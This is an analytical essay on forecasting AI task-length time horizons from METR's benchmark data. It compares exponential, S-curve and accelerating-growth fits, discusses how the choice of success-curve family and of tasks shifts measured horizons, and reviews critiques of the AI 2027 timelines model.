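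Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at a larger size. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 48% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden new ability, and an 8% chance of seeing the reverse. Averaging many runs at each size would reveal the gradual trend. But even a perfect forecast of that average would give only the odds that the one large model the developer can afford to train will succeed.

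## Exponential growth or levelling off in AI task length

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from METR's time horizons by fitting different curves to them. In 2025, METR fitted an exponential and projected that AI systems would manage month-long software tasks by about 2029. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to mostly the same measurements and found that growth had already passed its peak. Both curves can now be checked against newer AI models, which were not in the data used to fit them.

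### METR's exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted their exponential trend to frontier models from GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 (2025), with a horizon of about 110 minutes. The fitted horizon doubles every 207 days. They resampled their task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times, refitting the line each time, and got a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. R-squared was at least 0.96, varying slightly with the data and method. Because the horizons span a factor of more than 3,000, the typical gap between the line and a single model's horizon can still be around 60% when R-squared is 0.96.

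The two alternatives compared with the exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola, both fitted badly. A straight line adds the same number of minutes every year, but almost all the gain since 2019 came in the last two years.

They also considered three more flexible models but set them aside for fear of overfitting. The first was a double exponential, which includes the ordinary exponential as a special case but can also accelerate. The second was a class of random growth models that can reach infinity and whose forecasts are often very uncertain. The third was a logistic curve. Because its early part looks like an exponential, they called it "essentially impossible to predict" whether or when growth would plateau.

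If the exponential trend continues, the time horizon reaches one month of work (167 hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between METR's tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered their main sources of uncertainty. There was already some sign of a change in the trend, because o3's horizon was above the line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Extending only the 2024–2025 trend put about half the probability for a one-month horizon in late 2026 and 2027, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

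### An S-curve through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, used METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The best-fitting logistic curve had its midpoint at 6 June 2025, so on that curve the horizon gained the most minutes per month around then and has gained fewer each month since.

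The paper plots the curve's ceiling but does not state its value. The ceiling is twice the curve's value at its midpoint, 6 June 2025. METR's horizons for frontier models released within about two months of that date were between 90 and 140 minutes, so the ceiling was probably between 3 and 5 hours.

The teams reached different answers partly because they measured error differently. Kwa and colleagues minimized squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues used the horizon itself. The next table shows the effect on five models. The S-curve in the table has the published midpoint, with a ceiling of 210 minutes and a growth rate of 0.75% a day chosen so that the curve passes close to the recent horizons. The exponential doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029.

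| Model | Measured horizon | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 0.0004 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 minutes | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 minutes | 42 minutes | 37 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 129 minutes | 85 minutes |

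When errors are measured in minutes, the exponential's total squared error is about 21 times the S-curve's, and almost all of it comes from GPT-5. On a log scale, the S-curve's total is about 260 times the exponential's, and almost all of it comes from GPT-2. The S-curve's value for GPT-2 is too low by a factor of about 5,000, but the difference is only two seconds, so it has almost no effect on a fit to raw times. In that fit, a 20% error on GPT-5 counts about 17 million times as much as a 20% error on GPT-2.

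The log scale suits these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length. Least squares on raw minutes treats a 20-minute error as equally likely for GPT-2 and GPT-5, which cannot be right because GPT-2's horizon is only 2 seconds.

A raw-time fit gives more weight to recent models, which an analyst could still defend because they are more relevant to the future. But the fit then depends on only the last few models, and a three-parameter curve can follow those points closely whether or not a ceiling exists.

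### The table of errors

Ge and colleagues report the mean squared error of five curves on the horizons in their data. The last column below is the square root of that error, assumed to be in minutes, which fits the size of the numbers.

| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in the horizon | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, S-curves | Probability of the task results | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
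| METR's exponential | Squared error in the log horizon | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, splines | Probability of the task results | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The table favors the single S-curve, because it is the only curve fitted to minimize the reported error. Two other results show how misleading the comparison can be. The two-component exponential includes METR's exponential as a limiting case, so its error could not have been larger if both curves had been fitted to minimize that error, but it is more than eight times as large. The two-component S-curve also includes the single S-curve as a limiting case, but its error is more than seven times as large.

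Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They add that they tested every curve on the data they used to fit it, and that their component models have more parameters than METR's. They still treat the low error of the two-component S-curve as a sign that, within their model, S-shaped growth is more plausible than exponential growth. That comparison is somewhat better because they fitted both versions by maximizing the same likelihood, but they judged the versions by error in minutes rather than by that likelihood.

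### Two technologies multiplied together

The second model in the paper gives a reason to expect a plateau. It separates a language model's basic ability from its reasoning, meaning its training to work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. For a model released on date d, the horizon is

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d) · T).

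Here b(d) is basic ability, r(d) is reasoning ability, and T is 1 for models that use reasoning and 0 for others. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the sizes of the two contributions. In the main version, b and r are both S-curves, so progress in one technology can keep the total growing after the other has slowed.

The fitted midpoint was 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second midpoint, when the latest surge in progress would begin to fade, is exactly a year later than the one from the single S-curve, even though both models have a built-in ceiling and the same researchers fitted them to the same AI systems.

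Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of S-curves grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. Their proof uses a simpler formula,

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard S-curve and the k midpoints are α apart. Long before the first midpoint, every factor grows at rate 1, so the product grows at rate k. Each factor that passes its midpoint soon stops contributing. With two factors, the growth rate falls from 2 to about 1 and then towards 0.

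On a log axis, this product can only bend downwards. METR's horizons have bent upwards, with a shorter doubling time since 2024 than over the whole series. The fitted model can reproduce that acceleration because its second factor, 1 + γ₂r, stays near 1 while reasoning is weak and then rises. The simplified proof drops the 1, so it does not apply to the acceleration that the full model was meant to explain.

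Both versions eventually level off because each multiplies two quantities that have ceilings. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is built into the model. The substantive question is whether researchers will find another advance as large as reasoning before reasoning stops improving, and it cannot be answered from 15 horizons.

### What METR wrote about S-curves

Ge and colleagues say that METR fitted a sigmoid (S-curve), found an inflection point far in the future, and therefore ruled out an early plateau. In the abstract of *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they repeat that METR claimed such a result.

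The current text by Kwa and colleagues does not support this account. In the appendix on alternative curves, they give no inflection point for a logistic and say that the timing of a plateau cannot be predicted from the data. Ge and colleagues cite the original preprint, which may have read differently. In the current version, though, METR's position is close to Ge and colleagues' own statement that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

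METR was less careful in its tracker's FAQ, where it calls the logistic "a poor fit" because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits the data as well as an exponential does. The FAQ's better argument is that early data barely constrain the ceiling. That is a reason not to trust any fitted ceiling, but it doesn't make continued exponential growth more likely.

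### Four trajectories with nearly equal scores

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data in February 2026 avoided part of the problem by fitting the results on individual tasks directly. It used a standard model from educational testing, in which

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Average difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, though tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. So if ability increases linearly over time, the time horizon grows exponentially.

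The analyst fitted four curves for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. The analyst then compared them by estimating how well each would predict results left out of the fit, summing the log probabilities of those results under each curve. The four totals differed by at most about 6 points. The curves' probability forecasts were also almost equally accurate, each with a Brier score of 0.067.

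Yet the forecasts differed widely. The saturating curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually did. Of those three, the quadratic and the power law accelerated. The straight line reached a horizon of 125 years of human work, at 80% success, about 1.7 years later than an equal mixture of the quadratic and the power law.

A METR researcher objected that the main analysis left out older models, and expected some of the curves to fit the trend since 2019 badly. When the analyst added them, the scores differed by only about 3 points, although a single smooth curve fit the change in trend around 2024 poorly.

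These near-ties are weaker evidence than they seem. The analysis allows each AI model's ability to depart from the trajectory and estimates it mostly from that model's many task results. If one result is left out, the model's other results therefore predict it well whatever the trajectory. Leaving out all the results of the newest models would have tested the trajectories more directly. The reanalysis shows that four different futures are compatible with the data, but not that the data support them equally.

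### What newer models showed

METR has measured several models released after the data used by Ge and colleagues. The first three horizons below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The forecasts use the same S-curve and exponential as the five-model comparison above.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon (95% interval) | S-curve | Exponential |
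|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 2.7 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 2.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 3.0 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.0 hours |

The estimated task length for Opus 4.6 is strong evidence against the fitted ceiling. The central estimate, 11 hours 59 minutes before rounding, is more than twice the ceiling's highest plausible value, and even the lower end of the interval is above 5 hours.

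The exponential did no better on these four models. Its forecasts were slightly lower than the S-curve's because it used the slower doubling time for the whole period since 2019. A faster exponential did much better. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. Extending GPT-5's revised horizon of about 3.5 hours at that rate gives about 9 hours for February 2026, well within the interval for Opus 4.6. The new measurements therefore favour the exponential family over the fitted S-curve, but they are also evidence against METR's original exponential.

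METR changed its task suite in January 2026, which complicates the comparison. According to METR, the change lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The new suite alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. But an increase of 55% is too small to explain the difference between a horizon of 3 hours and one of 12.

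Removing the 11% increase from METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 gives about 4.8 hours on the old suite, which is near or above the fitted ceiling. METR had added Opus 4.5 to its tracker on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint by Ge and colleagues, but the preprint's data ended one model earlier. The interval for Opus 4.5 was too wide to refute the S-curve by itself, but including the model would probably have raised the ceiling.

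Estimates of the longest horizons depend heavily on analysis choices, and METR (2026) explained in March that this sensitivity was growing as models solved most of its tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks, so an apparent plateau or jump above that level could come from the test rather than the models.

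In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks with new measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with growth from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, which implies a doubling time of about four months.

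If that figure is roughly right, it also exceeds the ceiling of the two-component model. Ge and colleagues wrote that this model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, when the exponential was at roughly 4 hours. By then both of the model's S-curves were past their midpoints, so each factor in the product could at most double, which put the ceiling at no more than about 17 hours.

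None of these measurements rules out a higher ceiling. If the true curve were logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it would be only 1.2% below an exponential at 12 hours and 4% below at 40 hours. METR's intervals are far too wide to show either difference.

Progress could also slow on some kinds of work before others. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations the models designed to be useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam cites internal OpenAI data on real research work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. This is evidence against applying METR's growth rate to all research work, though four months of slower growth is not yet a plateau.

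### Predicting from how long a trend has lasted

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites the S-curve's failure to argue that forecasters need a specific reason to predict a plateau. He accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, but objects that forecasters often expect it to happen just as they make their forecast. His other examples are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilize, and energy forecasts that growth in solar power would soon stop.

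He is somewhat unfair to Ge and colleagues, who presented their curve as a plausible alternative and called continued exponential growth plausible too. But they gave the conference version a more confident title than the preprint, and they argue in both abstracts that the data do not support exponential growth.

Alexander recommends Lindy's law to forecasters who know nothing about the cause of a trend. Under this rule, a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the trend in AI from 2019, so he expects it to continue for about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

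The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's lifetime, so that the elapsed share F is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If t years have passed, the whole lifetime is t/F, and the remaining time is t/F − t. This is less than s years whenever F is greater than t/(t + s), which has probability

P(trend ends within s years) = s/(t + s).

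With t = 7 and s = 2, the probability is 2/9, or 22%. It reaches one half at s = t, so the median remaining time is seven years. The mean is infinite because very long lifetimes remain too likely.

The result depends on when the trend began, which is hard to choose under Alexander's rule of counting from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's doubling time shortened around 2024, which would make the current trend only about two years old when he wrote.

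| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 9 years |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 2 years |

If task length doubles every 131 days, it will take about 16 months to grow from 12 hours to one month of work. Lindy's law gives an 84% chance that the trend lasts that long if it began in 2019, but only 60% if it began in 2024. The trend could also end because growth speeds up, as it did in 2024, so neither figure gives the chance of a plateau.

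The rule also gives no warning that a trend is about to end. If a forecaster applies it throughout a trend that lasts ten years, the median forecast is too short for the first five years and too long for the last five. The estimated chance that the trend ends within a year falls steadily, from 50% after one year to 10% after nine, when the trend has one year left. Averaged over the trend's whole life, the forecasts are right as often as their stated probabilities imply, but the probability given to continuation is highest just before the trend ends.

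Alexander's examples cannot show how often the rule works, because he chose them as cases in which people predicted a plateau too early. A fair test would need trends chosen without knowing how they ended, including any that levelled off when predicted. He mentions one trend that did level off, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when governments and companies saw too little reason to pay for anything faster.

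He treats Lindy's law as a default for people without a model, and asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain what will cause it and when it will happen. Ge and colleagues expect a plateau because gains from reasoning will run out unless another breakthrough replaces them. They have no independent estimate of when, because their dates came from the fitted curves. An engineer who knew the limits of a ramjet could have estimated its top speed before the record stopped rising, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how far reasoning can extend a time horizon.

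## How the assumed success curve changes a measured time horizon

METR estimates each AI system's time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to its successes and failures and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A curve from another family can cross 50% at a different length. Forecasters who debate whether time horizons follow an exponential or an S-curve treat these estimates as data, so the choice of family for the success curve can introduce bias before they fit a trend.

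### From test results to a horizon

METR's logistic curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR fits both for each system separately by maximum likelihood, using results on about 230 tasks. It groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

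Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon,

t₈₀ = h·(1/4)^(1/β).

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its slope was only about 0.6, since 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours.

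The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit success on easy tasks and success on hard tasks separately. As a result, a system that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as Thomas Kwa pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR.

### How easy tasks move the estimate for hard ones

In a March 2026 note for METR, statistician Alexander Barry demonstrated the opposite effect. He changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours.

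The reason is that the slope became steeper. The table compares the two curves, with slopes worked out from the horizons.

| Task length | Original results (h = 12 hours, β ≈ 0.6) | Perfect on short tasks (h = 9 hours, β ≈ 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

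On the steeper curve, the chance of failing a one-minute task is 0.25%. One such failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.0, nearly nine times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. A few careless mistakes on very short tasks therefore make the fitted slope shallower. The two curves give the same success rate at 5.5 hours, but the shallower one reaches 50% at a longer task length.

More results on very long tasks would limit this effect, but METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours. Barry found that changing the short tasks substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

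The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also made the curves too shallow. Its fitting procedure included a penalty on β², a common precaution against overfitting. According to Barry, the penalty lengthened the 50% horizons of strong systems, shortened those of weak ones, and generally shortened 80% horizons.

Failures on a few long tasks can also distort the fit. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but none of the six tasks between two and four hours long. The fitted curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes, even though the system solved most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

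### Eleven other curves

Barry fitted METR's data with eleven alternatives to the standard curve. They included the following.

| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Shared slope | Uses one β for all systems, while each keeps its own h |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies the logistic by 0.995, so even a trivial task fails about once in 200 attempts |
| Cauchy curve | Approaches certainty much more slowly: where the logistic gives a 0.25% chance of failure, it gives about 5% |
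| Weibull curve | Uses p = e^(−(t/λ)^κ), which treats failure as an event that can happen at any moment of the task |
| Monotone spline | Joins polynomial pieces into a smooth curve that can only fall |
| Isotonic regression | Allows any shape that never rises with task length |

The other methods included local regression, a rolling average, and versions that minimized squared error instead of maximizing the likelihood. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems generally varied less. Most alternatives shortened the 50% horizons of recent systems, and many lengthened their 80% horizons, as one would expect if the standard curve is too shallow.

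Estimates for four of the methods follow from other figures in Barry's note.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

Barry compared the curves' predictions by leaving out one system's attempts on one family of tasks, refitting the curve, and predicting the missing results. He repeated this for every system and family. The shared slope scored best on both squared error and likelihood. Local regression, the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions came next, with similar scores.

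He had also tried moving each system's slope part of the way towards the average. Predictions kept improving as the slopes moved closer together, and moving them all the way gives every system the same slope. This suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system added more noise than information.

METR's headline figure of 12 hours therefore came from a curve that predicted held-out results less well than the curve that gave 8.4 hours. The test does not prove that 8.4 hours is more accurate, because it averaged over all systems and task lengths, while the two curves' disagreement about Opus 4.6 concerns the longest tasks.

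The difference could matter for a forecast. Suppose an analyst draws a trend line through two systems, GPT-5 at 3.5 hours and Opus 4.6 about six months later. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, the trend doubles every 102 days and reaches one month of work about 13 months after Opus 4.6's release. If it is 8.4 hours, the trend doubles every 144 days and takes about 20 months to reach that point. A trend fitted to a longer series of systems would change less, and GPT-5's horizon would probably change somewhat too. But a bias that mainly affects the newest systems changes the trend's slope as well as its level.

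### Why the choice of tasks matters more

Barry thinks the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals, which come from resampling the tasks and attempts, often extend a factor of two in each direction. The time horizons estimated with alternative curves mostly fell within those intervals.

Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has made public changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most systems. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, a larger reduction than any of the reasonable alternative curves produced. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in all or nearly all of its attempts on four of these tasks, on which its predecessor had succeeded half the time or less. Anthropic, which develops both systems, told METR that it had not trained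 on the public tasks.

The task lengths are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data are often partly due to chance. This probably raises the measured horizons of the strongest systems.

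To estimate the effect, he added more noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Under the standard curve, this lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7.6. The horizons from the four curves in the table above, which had ranged from 8.4 to 12 hours, now ranged from 6.8 to 7.9. Much of the difference between the curves' estimates may therefore have come from errors in the task lengths.

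The correction itself extrapolates from an assumed curve, an exponential relation between noise and horizon. Barry warns against relying on its exact figures. When he added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on the horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase.

### Higher success rates

An 80% horizon also depends on whether the analyst means a typical task of a given length or a randomly chosen one. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, but half of all one-hour tasks are easier than that by two units of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and half are harder by the same amount. Its chances on the two halves are 97% and 35%, which average 66%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%. The tasks would have to be shorter for the average to reach 80%. If the chance on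 a typical task were 50%, the two effects would cancel and the average would also be 50%.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. METR's estimate was about 15 minutes. Moss at first described METR's method as measuring success on typical tasks, but withdrew this after Kwa replied that a logistic curve fitted to all the tasks already reflects their variation in difficulty.

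Barry used the random-task definition in his own Bayesian model, and his 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had overstated how much difficulty varies by including tasks whose human times were only guesses. So even with an agreed definition, the 80% horizon depends heavily on how much difficulty is assumed to vary.

At 99%, the choice of curve matters even more, because there are few failures to fit the curve to. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses an analysis in which the Weibull fitted METR's data almost as well as the logistic, and puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one twentieth of the logistic's. The ratio depends on how the curves are matched. A Weibull with κ = 0.6, which Ord gives as typical of AI systems, has a 99% horizon about a fifth as long as that of a logistic with the same 50% horizon and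 the same steepness at that point.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on theoretical grounds but says the data cannot settle the question. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon, which METR does not report, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

### One shape for every system

Kwa thought a monotone spline would describe success better than a logistic, but said METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Barry's separate splines for each system did not beat the shared-slope logistic.

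Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, made the curve more flexible without giving every system its own shape. Using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, they fitted

ln(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β·f(log t).

Each system j has its own ability αⱼ, but all systems share the slope β and the spline f. The spline converts human time into difficulty for AI and can only rise. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes the shared-slope logistic.

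METR's standard method estimates two parameters for each system, or 52 in all. The shared-slope logistic has 27, and a shared spline adds only a few more. The spline can take shapes that METR's curve cannot, even though it uses fewer parameters in total.

Nguyen and Fithian think METR's splines failed to improve predictions because each system was given its own spline. A single system's results give little information about the curve's whole shape, since it solves nearly all the shortest tasks it attempts and, if it is weak, almost none of the long ones. Pooling results in a shared fit reduces the noise in the estimated shape, because weak systems help to show how difficulty rises among short tasks and strong systems do the same for long tasks.

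Sharing a curve across systems requires assuming that human time translates into difficulty in the same way for every system. Kwa and colleagues provide some support for this, since they found an average correlation of 0.73 between systems in which tasks they solved. But a system with an unusual strength, such as Opus 4.6 on RE-Bench, fits the assumption less well. Adding systems also doesn't increase the number of tasks, so the shared curve can still reflect peculiarities of METR's suite.

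Nguyen and Fithian's second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and it allows for similarity between tasks in one family and between repeated attempts at one task. If attempts were independent, a system would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks.

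They tested both models on task families left out of the fit, using 12 scores that combined four measures of prediction error with three ways of weighting the tasks. One measure tests the 50% horizon directly by counting failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. Both models had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic on all 12, which in turn beat METR's standard curve on 11.

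The 12 scores overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent wins. For most individual systems, the uncertainty was also too large to show that the second model did better. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the new curves and the shared-slope logistic were almost identical, so the spline does little to correct the most recent horizons.

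### A nearly flat stretch

The shared spline is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range take people very different amounts of time but are about equally difficult for AI. One possible reason is that human time includes some fixed overhead. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of people attempting tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that many spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

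When a system's success rate hardly changes with task length, a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot. Suppose a system succeeds on 50% of 2-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks. A gain of four percentage points on the 30-minute tasks would raise its horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

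They do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially, and their fits do not use release dates. When they rescaled the abilities from their second model to match METR's horizons on a log scale, the two agreed almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's horizons thus track overall ability closely, even where they misstate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. A METR employee and another commenter, replying to *How to game the METR plot*, also found the exponential trend with other success curves.

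Forecasts of much longer horizons assume that difficulty will keep rising with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect this beyond METR's longest tasks, where the relation could again become unusually flat or steep. If it became flat, a small gain in ability could raise the measured horizon from days to weeks. If it became steep, the horizon could appear to level off while ability kept growing at the same rate.

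## Accelerating growth, breaks in trend and the choice of scale

Forecasters who agree on the current time horizon and how fast it is doubling can still disagree by years about when it will reach a given length. Some expect each doubling to take less time than the last. Others start the trend in a different year or extend a different measure of progress.

### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose the 50% time horizon is 16 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If T is the first doubling time and d is the ratio of each doubling time to the last, here 0.9, then n doublings take

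T + T·d + T·d² + … + T·d^(n−1) = T·(1 − d^n)/(1 − d).

As n grows, d^n approaches zero and the total approaches T/(1 − d), which is 40 months. Any number of doublings fits into those 40 months, so the horizon reaches infinity at a finite date.

Starting from 16 hours, the horizon reaches one month of work (167 hours) after 3.4 doublings and 250,000 hours (125 years of work at 2,000 hours a year) after 13.9 doublings. The next table shows how many months it takes to reach each level.

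| Each doubling takes | 167 hours | 250,000 hours | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 13.5 | 55.7 | Never |
| 5% less time | 12.7 | 40.8 | 80 |
| 10% less time | 12.0 | 30.8 | 40 |
| 15% less time | 11.3 | 23.9 | 26.7 |

At one month of work, the four forecasts are only about two months apart. METR's intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which is equivalent to four months of growth at this pace, so it would be hard to distinguish the curves using measurements up to that point. At 250,000 hours, the forecasts differ by more than two and a half years.

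The accelerating curve is related to the hyperbola. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon after t months is 16/(1 − t/40)^6.58 hours. The formula gives no meaningful value after month 40.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used a curve of this kind in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They wanted to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two models extrapolated METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes. It gave 45% weight to a curve in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

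A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique that June. One objection was that the date when the horizon becomes infinite, T/(1 − d), does not depend on where the horizon starts. With the same first doubling time, a horizon that started at a nanosecond would become infinite on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. The original model also treated the 10% as certain, although few other numbers affected the result as much.

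titotal then fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data. They matched the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

The *AI 2027* team's second model shows how a sensitivity test can miss the values that matter. The team fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0, tried ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, and found little change. But all of these ceilings are above 1.5, and titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached the target. The final simulations did not use the fitted curve, because each forecaster entered a range of dates directly.

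The AI Futures Project's forecasters agree in their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that many curves fit the data. They defend publishing a model because people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and they think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They also concede a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI's help with research. Fixing it moved the median date nine months later. One forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after they made all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, and a few of their own. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

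The AI Futures Project replies to the nanosecond objection that the doubling time should depend on the horizon, not on the calendar date. A system with a shorter horizon is at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. In the example above, one hour is four doublings below 16 hours, so the doubling time there would be 4/0.9⁴ = 6.1 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 61 months instead of 40.

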